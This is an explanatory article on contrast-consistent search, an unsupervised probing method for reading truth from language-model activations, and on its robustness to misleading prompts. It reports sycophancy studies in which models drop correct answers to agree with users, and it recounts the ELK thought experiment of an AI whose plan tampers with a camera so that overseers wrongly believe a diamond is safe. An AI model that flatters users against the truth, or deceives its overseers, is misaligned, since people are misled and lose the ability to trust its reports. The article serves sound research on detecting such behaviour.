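# Contrast-consistent search under misleading prompts: recovering the truth or a simulated opinion

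## The difference between what a language model says and what it knows

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for getting answers to yes-or-no questions from a language model without using the text it produces. A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. While the network processes a text, it computes large arrays of numbers, and CCS looks for the answer in those numbers without using any examples of right and wrong answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS as a step toward finding "what language models know, distinct from what they say".

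As shorthand, "says" refers to a model's output, and "knows", in this literature, refers to information about the world that the trained network encodes, whether or not it appears in the output. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses "knowledge" in this sense, which leaves open whether a model has anything like a mind.

### Why the output can be false

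A language model learns by imitating text that people wrote, some of which is false, so it does well on its training objective by repeating misconceptions that appear often in that text. Models can also copy errors from their prompt. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task with the labels systematically swapped, so that, for instance, every positive film review was labelled "negative". GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, classified 65.5% of new items correctly after correct examples and 37.4% after swapped ones, averaged over fourteen datasets. On tasks with more than two labels, its errors tended to match the swapped label, so GPT-J was copying the false pattern rather than just making random errors.

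Training on human approval is another source of false output. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to produce responses that this network scores highly. Raters who cannot check an answer may reward one that merely looks right. Raters may also reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 such comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, although people also tended to favour truthful responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls what a model can learn from such data an "agreement is good" heuristic. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 model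 update, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, lists a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the changes that may have made the model more sycophantic.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user's stated views even when this makes its answers less accurate. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. When the model gets a multiple-choice question alone, it correctly picks option D, helium. When the user asks the same question in a separate conversation and adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, the model answers B.

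Language models often agree with a wrong opinion stated in the prompt. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven small models agreed with a wrong opinion placed before exam questions 63.7% of the time on average. The rate varies considerably among newer and larger models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often a model switched to the user's answer when it conflicted with the model's own, on questions where the user was right half the time. Claude Sonnet 5 switched in 78% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 21%.

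Shapira and colleagues doubt that the wish for approval explains all of this. In one of their tests, the models were told that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer, and the user's false claim still shifted their answers by about as much. The same claim shifted them further when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source. On this reading, the model gives too much weight to assertions in its context. This matters for finding the truth inside the network, because a model that flatters its user may still hold the right answer internally, while one that has taken the user's claim as evidence may have changed its internal answer too. Telling these cases apart requires examining the network's intermediate computations.

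### Activations, layers and probes

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer adds something to the vector, partly through components called attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text. The vectors at all these stages are the model's activations. Normally the model uses only the last layer's vector to predict the next word.

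One can picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a linear direction as an arrow through that space. Suppose the points for true statements tend to lie further along some arrow than the points for false ones. Then position along the arrow works as a measure of truth, at least for those statements. A probe is a small classifier built on this idea. Given an activation $h$, it computes

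$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $w$ is the direction, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so that $p$ can serve as a probability. Training a probe means choosing $w$ and $b$. The language model itself does not change.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes to detect whether the model Gemma-3-4B dropped or kept a correct answer after the user expressed mild doubt. At layer 15 the probe was right 99.6% of the time. Such accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Probes on another part of each layer, the multilayer perceptron, reached 97.3%, yet pushing the activations along those probes' directions often failed to make the model less sycophantic.

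To see whether the right answer survives inside a model whose output is wrong, Halawi and colleagues decoded GPT-J's predictions from its intermediate layers, as if the network had stopped early. Accuracy was similar after correct and swapped examples up to about layer 13, then diverged. Removing everything after layer 16 raised accuracy after swapped examples from 37.4% to 47.7%. The later layers had therefore been overwriting some correct answers, though removing them recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

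The evidence on sycophancy is more divided. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve open models and found that a small set of attention heads carries a signal of falsehood both when the model assesses a claim on its own and when a user asserts one, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Switching these heads off in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely changed (69% before, 70% after). Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. But Wang and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, once the prompt contains the user's opinion, the later layers never form a strong preference for the correct answer. Chen and colleagues also found that the heads that retrieve the answer carry the correct option when the question appears alone, but the user's option when the prompt includes an opinion.

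These findings can all be true. Pandey measured a signal that a statement is false, while Wang, Chen and their colleagues traced which answer the network was moving toward as its output. The signal of falsehood may persist in one part of the network after a wrong answer has displaced the right one in another, so success in reading knowledge from activations can depend heavily on which activations a researcher reads.

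### Probing with and without labels

Researchers usually train probes with supervision. They collect statements, label each one true or false, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the probe's outputs match the labels. This works well when correct labels exist, and studies of CCS use supervised probes as a ceiling for comparison.

Training a probe on labelled examples requires someone who knows the correct answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task on which language models outperform people. Five human annotators labelled it, and their labels were right 60% of the time on the test questions. An unsupervised method other than CCS reached 80%, as high as training on the correct labels. A probe trained on labels like the annotators' would learn their systematic mistakes along with whatever they got right.

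One way around this is to train the probe on easy questions, where people are sure of the answers, and then apply it to hard ones. This sometimes works. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats an experiment on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes trained only on prompts without "Bob" could recover the correct answers from the activations in prompts with "Bob". But the researchers could check this result because they knew the correct answers to both kinds of prompt. For questions whose answers nobody can verify, they would have to trust that the probe still works.

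*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when a model answers truthfully, its output and the correct answer are the same, so a probe fitted on such cases might be tracking either. The direction a probe finds also does not always transfer from one kind of material to another. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to detect sycophancy about facts and tested them on sycophancy about matters of opinion. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.91 in Gemma-3-12B and from 0.91 to 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. These probes were trained to detect sycophancy, not truth, but a truth probe trained on easy questions carries the same kind of risk.

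Farquhar and colleagues add that nobody has a ground truth for what a model knows, as opposed to what people think they know. An unsupervised probe doesn't need one, because it works from activations alone. It has to identify truth by some structural property, and CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But without labels, the researcher can't specify what the probe should detect, so something else has to guarantee that the pattern it finds is the truth.

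### Eliciting latent knowledge

The standard form of this difficulty comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, which researches AI safety. In the report's example, an AI operates a vault that holds a diamond, with a camera pointed at the diamond. The AI contains a predictor, a network that takes the footage so far and a proposed series of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI searches through many series of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

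Some of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or with the diamond stolen and the camera tampered with so that it still shows one. In either case, the predicted footage would look perfect. But to predict correctly that a tampered camera will go on showing a diamond, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train the predictor to report that information.

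The obvious approach is to attach a reporter, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of events into an answer. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

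On every training scene the person's belief is correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong. If the diamond is gone and the camera has been hacked, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

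Better labels would not rule out a reporter that simulates a human. The person who planned the tampering could supply the labels, knowing what an onlooker would miss. But a reporter that simulates a more careful human, one who checks for every trick a human could devise, would fit those labels too, and would still fail on tricks beyond human understanding. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that drew 197 proposals, and gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One family would reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter could satisfy that rule by using the internal state as a source of randomness to pick among the situations a person would consider possible.

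These are worst-case arguments about imagined systems, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious which kind of reporter would result from training. Still, something like a human simulator could naturally arise in a language model, since predicting human writing requires predicting what people with all sorts of beliefs would write. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models trained on labels from weaker ones, predicts that superhuman models will be very good at imitating their human supervisors. In its experiments, however, the strongest models copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller models did.

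Burns and colleagues present CCS as a way to make practical progress, with existing models, on a closely related problem. They claim that it still finds the correct answer when a misleading prompt has pushed the model's output toward a false one. Farquhar and colleagues claim that the same method can find somebody's opinion instead. If the prompt includes the view of a character named Alice, for example, the probe may learn to predict what Alice thinks.

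## How contrast-consistent search finds a direction without labels

CCS uses a list of yes-or-no questions and a language model's activations to train a probe that can answer new questions. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. Burns and colleagues write out every question once with each answer, record the model's activations for both versions, and search for a direction along which the two versions fall on opposite sides.

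### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is the same question written twice, once with each answer attached. For example, the researcher asks whether the film review "I loved this movie" is positive or negative, then attaches the answer "positive" to one copy of the question and "negative" to the other. Burns and colleagues call the two resulting texts $x^+$ and $x^-$. One is true and the other is false. For a factual question such as "Are cats mammals?", $x^+$ ends in "Yes" and $x^-$ in "No".

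The method works with any two answers that exclude each other. For news articles with four possible topics, Burns and colleagues paired the correct topic with a randomly chosen wrong one and listed the two in random order as choice 1 and choice 2. They then made two texts, one ending with each choice. They therefore used labels to write the questions, but not to train the probe.

The model reads each text separately, and the researcher keeps the activation vector at the last token. Models such as GPT-J process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole question and proposed answer. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default. Three of their models, T5, UnifiedQA and T0, have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They used whichever part generally gave a lower training loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA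 and the decoder for T0.

The choice of layer and token matters more than this default suggests. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, added distracting words after the answer and found that GPT-J's accuracy was then much higher at earlier layers than at the last. Roger's explanation is that the last layer, at the last position, mostly holds what the model needs to predict the next word, which may no longer include whether the preceding statement was true.

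### What normalisation removes

The two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as their truth, so a probe could learn the word instead. A probe that gave probability 1 to every text ending in "yes" and 0 to every text ending in "no" would look perfectly consistent, but it would answer "yes" to every question.

To prevent this, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them. They do the same for the "no" texts with their own average:

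$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the activation for text $x$, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the two averages. They also rescale each half, which matters less.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. The first is 5 for texts ending in "yes" and −5 for texts ending in "no". The second is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. Given four questions, two whose correct answer is "yes" and two whose correct answer is "no", the average "yes" activation is (5, 0) and the average "no" activation is (−5, 0). After subtracting each group's average from its activations, the first number is 0 everywhere and the second is still 1 or −1, so the activations differ only by whether the text is true.

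The subtraction works this neatly because half of the correct answers were "yes". If all four had been "yes", every "yes" text would be true, the averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and every activation would become (0, 0). Normalisation would have removed the information about truth along with the answer word. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* makes this argument and tests it on two of the 2022 datasets. CCS tolerated moderate imbalance on these two datasets, but its accuracy fell considerably once the answers were split about 20/80 on film reviews and about 10/90 on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

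Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in all their datasets, which a researcher can't do without labels. The answers to some questions would be severely imbalanced. The same post gives the example of asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer is hopefully almost always "no".

### The probe and its two losses

The probe has the form described earlier, applied to the normalised activations:

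$$p(x) = \sigma(w^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

Its output is supposed to be the probability that the text $x$ is true. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make a loss as small as possible, and the loss for each question has two parts. The consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2$$

It is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence loss is

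$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

and it is zero when the probe gives at least one of the two texts a probability of 0. CCS minimises the sum of the two, averaged over all the contrast pairs.

Once training is over, the probe has two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes": $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. They needn't agree exactly, so Burns and colleagues average them:

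$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)\right)$$

A score above 0.5 counts as "yes". The table works through some possible outputs.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | "Yes" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
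| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 are slightly inconsistent and fairly confident, and they give a score of 0.85, which counts as a "yes". Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have zero consistency loss but favor neither answer. The confidence loss, which is 0.25 in this case, discourages such outputs. The consistency loss is still needed, because a probe that assigned both texts a probability of 0 would have no confidence loss.

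Training starts from a random direction and uses gradient descent to adjust it in small steps that reduce the loss, for 1,000 passes through the data. Burns and colleagues repeat this ten times from different random starts and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that also needs no labels.

The accuracy of CCS can depend heavily on its random start. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS on Llama-2-7b from 30 different starts for each of nine datasets. On statements about which country a city is in, every start gave an accuracy of about 99%. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%.

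Schouten and Bloem also examined what each loss contributes. If the confidence loss only ruled out the uninformative answer of 0.5 and 0.5, then one could drop it and rule out that answer by other means, such as fixing the length of $w$ so that it can't shrink to zero. They tried this, and accuracy stayed low. On Amazon product reviews, the consistency loss alone gave 67%, and their substitutes for the confidence loss gave between 64% and 72%. The confidence loss alone gave 94%, as good as full CCS. (They used a symmetric version of it, which also rewards probabilities near 1.)

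Their explanation is that confident outputs require activations that lie far from zero along the chosen direction, so the confidence loss favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with hardly any variation, every output is close to 0.5, which automatically makes the outputs consistent. CCS therefore looks more like a search for a prominent feature than a test of logic. A prominent feature is a property of the inputs that accounts for much of the variation in the activations, and CCS also checks that this feature flips between the two answers.

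The trained probe does not always keep its low loss on new questions. A probe that ignores its input can reach a loss of 0.2 at best, by giving every text a probability of 0.4. Roger found that CCS probes sometimes did worse than that on test questions, often because they rated both texts in a pair as true or both as false. Their answers were still mostly right, since they tended to give the correct text a higher probability than the wrong one. A histogram in the 2022 paper shows clean separation between "yes" and "no", but it plots the questions used for training.

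### Which side means "true"

The second and third rows of the table have the same loss and opposite answers. A probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one has a total loss of zero, and so does a probe with these outputs swapped. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but something else must determine which group is "yes".

Burns and colleagues compute the accuracy both ways on each test set and report the higher figure. As Roger points out, this takes one bit of information from the correct answers. No probe can then score below 50%, and an untrained probe with a random direction will usually score higher. *CCS on Compound Sentences* reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Random probes averaged 60% in Llama 2 70B and 65% in Llama 3 70B. CCS averaged 76% in both, and supervised probes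 reached 98%.

Choosing the better labelling would raise the accuracy of coin-flipping by only about two percentage points on a test of 400 questions. Random probes do better because many directions carry some information about the answer. CCS improves on them, but its accuracy of 76% is only 11 points above their 65%, compared with 26 points above 50%.

Burns and colleagues proposed a way to tell which group is the "true" one without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" in one group and "cats are reptiles" in the other. If the groups correspond to truth, one of these statements is true and the other is false, even if the researcher doesn't know which. Their conjunction, "cats are mammals and cats are reptiles", must therefore be false, so whichever group the probe assigns it to is the "false" group. Joining the statements with "or" instead produces a true statement, which would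 identify the "true" group in the same way.

Burns and colleagues described this only in principle. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) carried it out in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, using conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. The method needs a probe that works on both simple and compound statements, and the evidence that probes do is mixed. In *CCS on Compound Sentences*, probes trained on simple answers were about as accurate on pairs of answers joined by "and" (75% in both Llama models) as on simple answers. Their accuracy fell to 64% and 61% on answers joined by "or", compared with 56% and 55% for random probes. The post suggests this is because "or" can mean either "one or both" or "one but not both". It did not use the compound statements to choose a sign, so these accuracies don't show how often the method would choose correctly.

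The conjunction method has not become standard. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for this kind of probe, handles the sign with Platt scaling, which rescales a classifier's scores with learned parameters and ordinarily needs labelled examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports the better of the two accuracies, as the 2022 paper did. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) uses labels to pick the sign that better separates true from false statements. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in model output, sets the sign with labels from the training data. Using labels does little harm in a benchmark, where they are already available, but someone using CCS on questions that nobody can answer would need either the conjunction method or a few questions with known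 answers to set the sign.

### Accuracy on ordinary questions

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting texts by topic, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, choosing the more plausible ending of a story, and answering questions of fact and common sense. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They used about nine wordings of the question per dataset.

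They mainly compared contrast-consistent search with zero-shot accuracy, which is how often the model's own output is correct without worked examples. A model may be biased towards one answer whatever the question, so they also calibrated this baseline by shifting the threshold until half of the predictions fell on each side, which raised its average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. As a ceiling, they trained supervised probes on the same activations with correct labels. The table shows accuracy in percent and includes the PCA probe, a simpler unsupervised method explained below.

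| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA probe | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |

The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, which inflates its zero-shot accuracy. Across the other five models, CCS beat the calibrated output by four points. Well over half of that gain came from T5, whose output was barely better than chance. On RoBERTa, CCS did worse than the output. The accuracy of CCS also varied less between wordings of the same question, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot.

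In 2022, these results were strong evidence that a researcher could get answers out of activations without labels, but weaker evidence that CCS recovers most of the information in them. Supervised probes scored 12.5 points higher on average, and over 16 points higher on GPT-J. GPT-J is the only one of the six models with the left-to-right design that today's chatbots use. Bashkansky and colleagues list CCS's poor performance on such models among the problems they set out to study.

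The code released with the paper had faults. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* notes, among other faults, that one version lacked the sigmoid in its linear probe and that the code computed the normalisation averages before splitting the questions into training and test sets. The central result still holds after corrections of this kind. Using a modified version of the code, Roger got 92% accuracy from a single CCS probe for UnifiedQA on datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90%.

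CCS has done less well on newer tasks. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, it reached 67% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 63% on TruthfulQA, and 53% on Alpaca, where the task is to pick the better of two chatbot responses. These are best-case figures, taken from whichever layer and sign scored highest. The paper's method, which does not use a probe, reached 77%, 91% and 68%.

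### Transfer and small samples

A probe might do well on one dataset by learning something peculiar to it. To check for this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on every other, including tasks with different answers, such as "positive" and "negative" in one and "yes" and "no" in another. On most datasets, the transferred probe did about as well as one trained on that dataset. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly higher than probes tested on the dataset they were trained on. Burns and colleagues speculate that the difference between right and wrong answers is especially clear in easy tasks like this one.

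The transfer was not quite complete, because each dataset was normalised separately. Applying a probe trained on film reviews to news topics required enough news questions to compute their averages, but not the answers to those questions. The direction itself did transfer. Roger's finding that one probe trained on all the datasets together loses little accuracy compared with separate probes also suggests that the datasets share a direction.

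CCS also needs few examples. Burns and colleagues trained it on 1, 2, 4 and more contrast pairs, drawing 32 random samples of each size. More pairs helped, but even a single pair sometimes gave good accuracy, and results differed greatly between datasets. They used the wording on which each model had the highest zero-shot accuracy, and choosing that wording requires labels. The results suggest that the direction is easy to find, presumably because the difference between the texts in a pair is prominent in the activations.

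### The PCA probe

If truth is the main remaining difference between the two texts in a pair, it should be possible to find it without a consistency loss. Burns and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction in which a set of points varies the most. They built and normalised the contrast pairs as before, subtracted the "no" activation from the "yes" activation in each pair, and took the direction of greatest variance among these differences. Questions whose differences fall on one side of zero along this direction get one answer, and the rest get the other. As in CCS, the method doesn't determine which side means "yes".

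This probe averaged 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS. A variant that looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters averaged 70.2%. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* concludes that the pairs do nearly all the work and the new loss adds little. The post also shows why such different procedures give similar results. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of the "yes" and "no" activations along some direction. Normalisation has made both averages zero, so the variance of the difference is

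$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

where $E$ means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, much as the confidence loss requires. The last term adds to the variance when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which is what consistency requires. PCA looks for the direction that makes the whole expression as large as possible, and so rewards roughly the same things as CCS.

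The two methods can still give very different results. Schouten and Bloem compared them on activations taken at the full stop after the answer rather than at the answer. On the statements about cities, the PCA probe's accuracy fell to 51% while CCS stayed at 98%. The direction with the second-greatest variance classified those statements with 97% accuracy, so the activations encoded truth, but some other difference between the texts varied more. The same happened with Amazon reviews, where PCA scored 53% and CCS 93%. PCA cannot distinguish truth from other prominent features, and later criticisms of CCS concern whether its loss does any better.

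### Answers that the output does not contain

CCS often agrees with the model's output, so it might only be recovering what the model is about to output. Burns and colleagues tried to rule this out by using a model whose output is nearly useless for the task, a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in hidden words. When no word is hidden, its most likely output at each position is usually the word already there. They also moved the answer away from the end by putting "the following movie review expresses a positive sentiment" (or a negative one) before the review. The last token then belonged to the review, where a sentiment label would not be a natural prediction.

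On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy in this setting, about the same as with the usual prompts. To measure how much information about the label the output contained, Burns and colleagues compared the model's scores for the words "positive" and "negative" at the last token, for each text in the pair. Predictions from these scores were right 71.6% of the time.

The activations held information that the output at that position did not, but the test covered only one model and one easy task. DeBERTa's output was also uninformative rather than false, because the setup didn't prompt it for an answer about the reviews. In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS worked better on middle layers than on the last one, which also suggests that it finds something other than the output.

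### When the method can work

According to Burns and colleagues, CCS requires a direction that separates true from false inputs well enough for a supervised probe to be accurate. For such a direction to exist, the model must be able to evaluate whether an input is true, and it must actually do so as it processes the input. They add that it isn't clear exactly when these two conditions hold.

It is easier to check whether a model can evaluate truth, at least on questions with known answers, than whether it is doing so at a given moment. A network that can name the capital of every country might not check a sentence against that information if the surrounding text is a fairy tale and the next word doesn't depend on it. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable setup. They did test a prompt that begins with a series of absurdly false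 answers. Such a prompt might change only the model's output, or it might stop the model from evaluating truth at all.

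## Accuracy when prompts push the model toward false answers

Nobody would need contrast-consistent search (CCS) if language models always answered truthfully, so its most important tests are those where something has made the model's output less accurate. Burns and colleagues included one such test in their 2022 paper, and a second group ran a harder one a year later. In both, the CCS probe kept its accuracy on the model UnifiedQA while that model's output got worse. Results on the other models are much weaker evidence that CCS is robust, and on one of them the probe failed as badly as the output.

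### A prefix of absurd answers

Language models imitate their context, so a model whose prompt contains several false answers should be more likely to produce another. Burns and colleagues wrote seven questions with absurd answers and put them before every question in their ten datasets. In this prefix, Abraham Lincoln was president of the United States in 1955, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, and Americans live for ten years. Two of the seven questions, including one about the square root of banana, have no right answer.

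If the prefix changes the model's output but not what it internally represents as true, a probe that reads this representation should keep its accuracy, while a probe that only predicts the output should lose about as much accuracy as the output does. The paper's description of the data preparation suggests that the probes' training texts also carried the prefix, but the paper does not state this.

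The table gives accuracy in percent, first without the prefix and then with it. The clustering probe is the variant of the PCA probe that looks for two tight clusters. The mean again excludes T0.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA probe | Clustering probe | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 | 65.7 → 65.6 | 63.6 → 62.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 | 77.0 → 77.4 | 77.9 → 76.5 | 86.1 → 86.3 |
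| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 | 60.8 → 61.1 | 61.9 → 62.0 | 78.1 → 79.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 | 68.3 → 69.4 | 67.4 → 67.2 | 84.6 → 86.3 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 | 78.8 → 76.7 | 80.0 → 83.4 | 89.8 → 90.1 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 → 65.4 | 71.2 → 71.2 | 70.1 → 70.0 | 70.2 → 70.3 | 83.7 → 84.3 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 | 65.3 → 64.6 | 79.0 → 74.6 | 90.5 → 90.3 |

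With the misleading prefix, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's output fell 9.5 points, while that of CCS rose 1.7. Burns and colleagues put the standard error of their averages at 0.8 points or less, so the drop is far too large to be chance, and the rise is small enough to ignore. The supervised probe's accuracy stayed at about 90%, so the prefix had not removed the answer from the activations. The PCA probe lost only 2.1 points and the clustering probe gained 3.4, so whatever protected CCS from the prefix also protected methods that don't use its loss function.

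The prefix hardly affected the other models' outputs. Averaged over RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J and T5, zero-shot accuracy rose by 0.2 points and CCS accuracy fell by about half a point. GPT-J's output became 3.2 points more accurate after the absurd answers. CCS was less robust than the output on DeBERTa, where it lost 3.1 points and the output lost 0.8. On T0, CCS lost 2.6 points and the output lost 2.3.

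Some of these models were poor subjects for the test. RoBERTa and DeBERTa don't write continuations of a text, so they could not continue a pattern of false answers. Burns and colleagues had instead trained both to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and used that judgement as the model's answer. T5 and GPT-J do produce text, but their accuracy was below 60% to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

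According to the paper's introduction, misleading prompts lowered zero-shot accuracy "by up to 9.5%" without lowering the accuracy of CCS. This is true of UnifiedQA, but that was the only one of the six models whose output accuracy dropped substantially. With the misleading prefix, UnifiedQA lost about one correct answer in ten but was still right 70.9% of the time.

### Imitated falsehood or unfamiliar input

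Burns and colleagues doubt that accuracy dropped because the answers in the prefix were false. They report in a footnote, without giving figures, that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. If correct answers lower accuracy as much as false ones, the model can't simply be copying false answers. They suggest that the prefix may instead lower accuracy because it makes the prompt unlike the model's training text.

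The footnote cites *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which found that replacing the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples mattered more for showing the model the format of the task, the kind of text to expect and the set of possible answers. By that account, the absurd prefix should lower accuracy whether its answers are true or false, because it shows the model short factual questions with free-form answers when the task is to label a film review "positive" or "negative".

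Other studies found that false examples can lower accuracy because they are false. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) concluded that models are insensitive to wrong labels only in some settings. In the experiments by Halawi and colleagues described earlier, GPT-J's accuracy with 40 examples was 28 points lower when the labels were swapped than when they were correct. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower with half-correct ones. The gap between correct and swapped labels tended to widen with more examples.

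These results are compatible with the footnote. The swapped examples came from the same task as the question and shared one systematic error, so GPT-J could learn a false rule and apply it. The absurd 2022 prefix has seven examples of a different task and no rule to learn. It did not reduce GPT-J's accuracy, whereas the swapped labels reduced it sharply, so the prefix is a weak way to make a model imitate falsehood.

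Burns and colleagues offer one piece of evidence on the other side. They looked at the 100 words, or parts of words, that UnifiedQA gave the highest probability after film reviews. Without the prefix, "positive" and "negative" came first, and variants such as "Neg" also ranked high. With the prefix, those two words stayed in the top 100, but their variants disappeared and irrelevant words ranked highest. Many of these were numbers, and several answers in the prefix contain numbers. Burns and colleagues take this as some evidence that the model was producing false text by imitating its context.

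The check shows that UnifiedQA imitated the style of the answers in the prefix, but it doesn't show that the model imitated their falsehood. A number is an irrelevant response to a film review rather than a false one, and a prefix with correct answers about life expectancy would contain numbers too. The zero-shot score also compares only the probabilities of the two labels, so a number can be more probable than both without changing which label scores higher.

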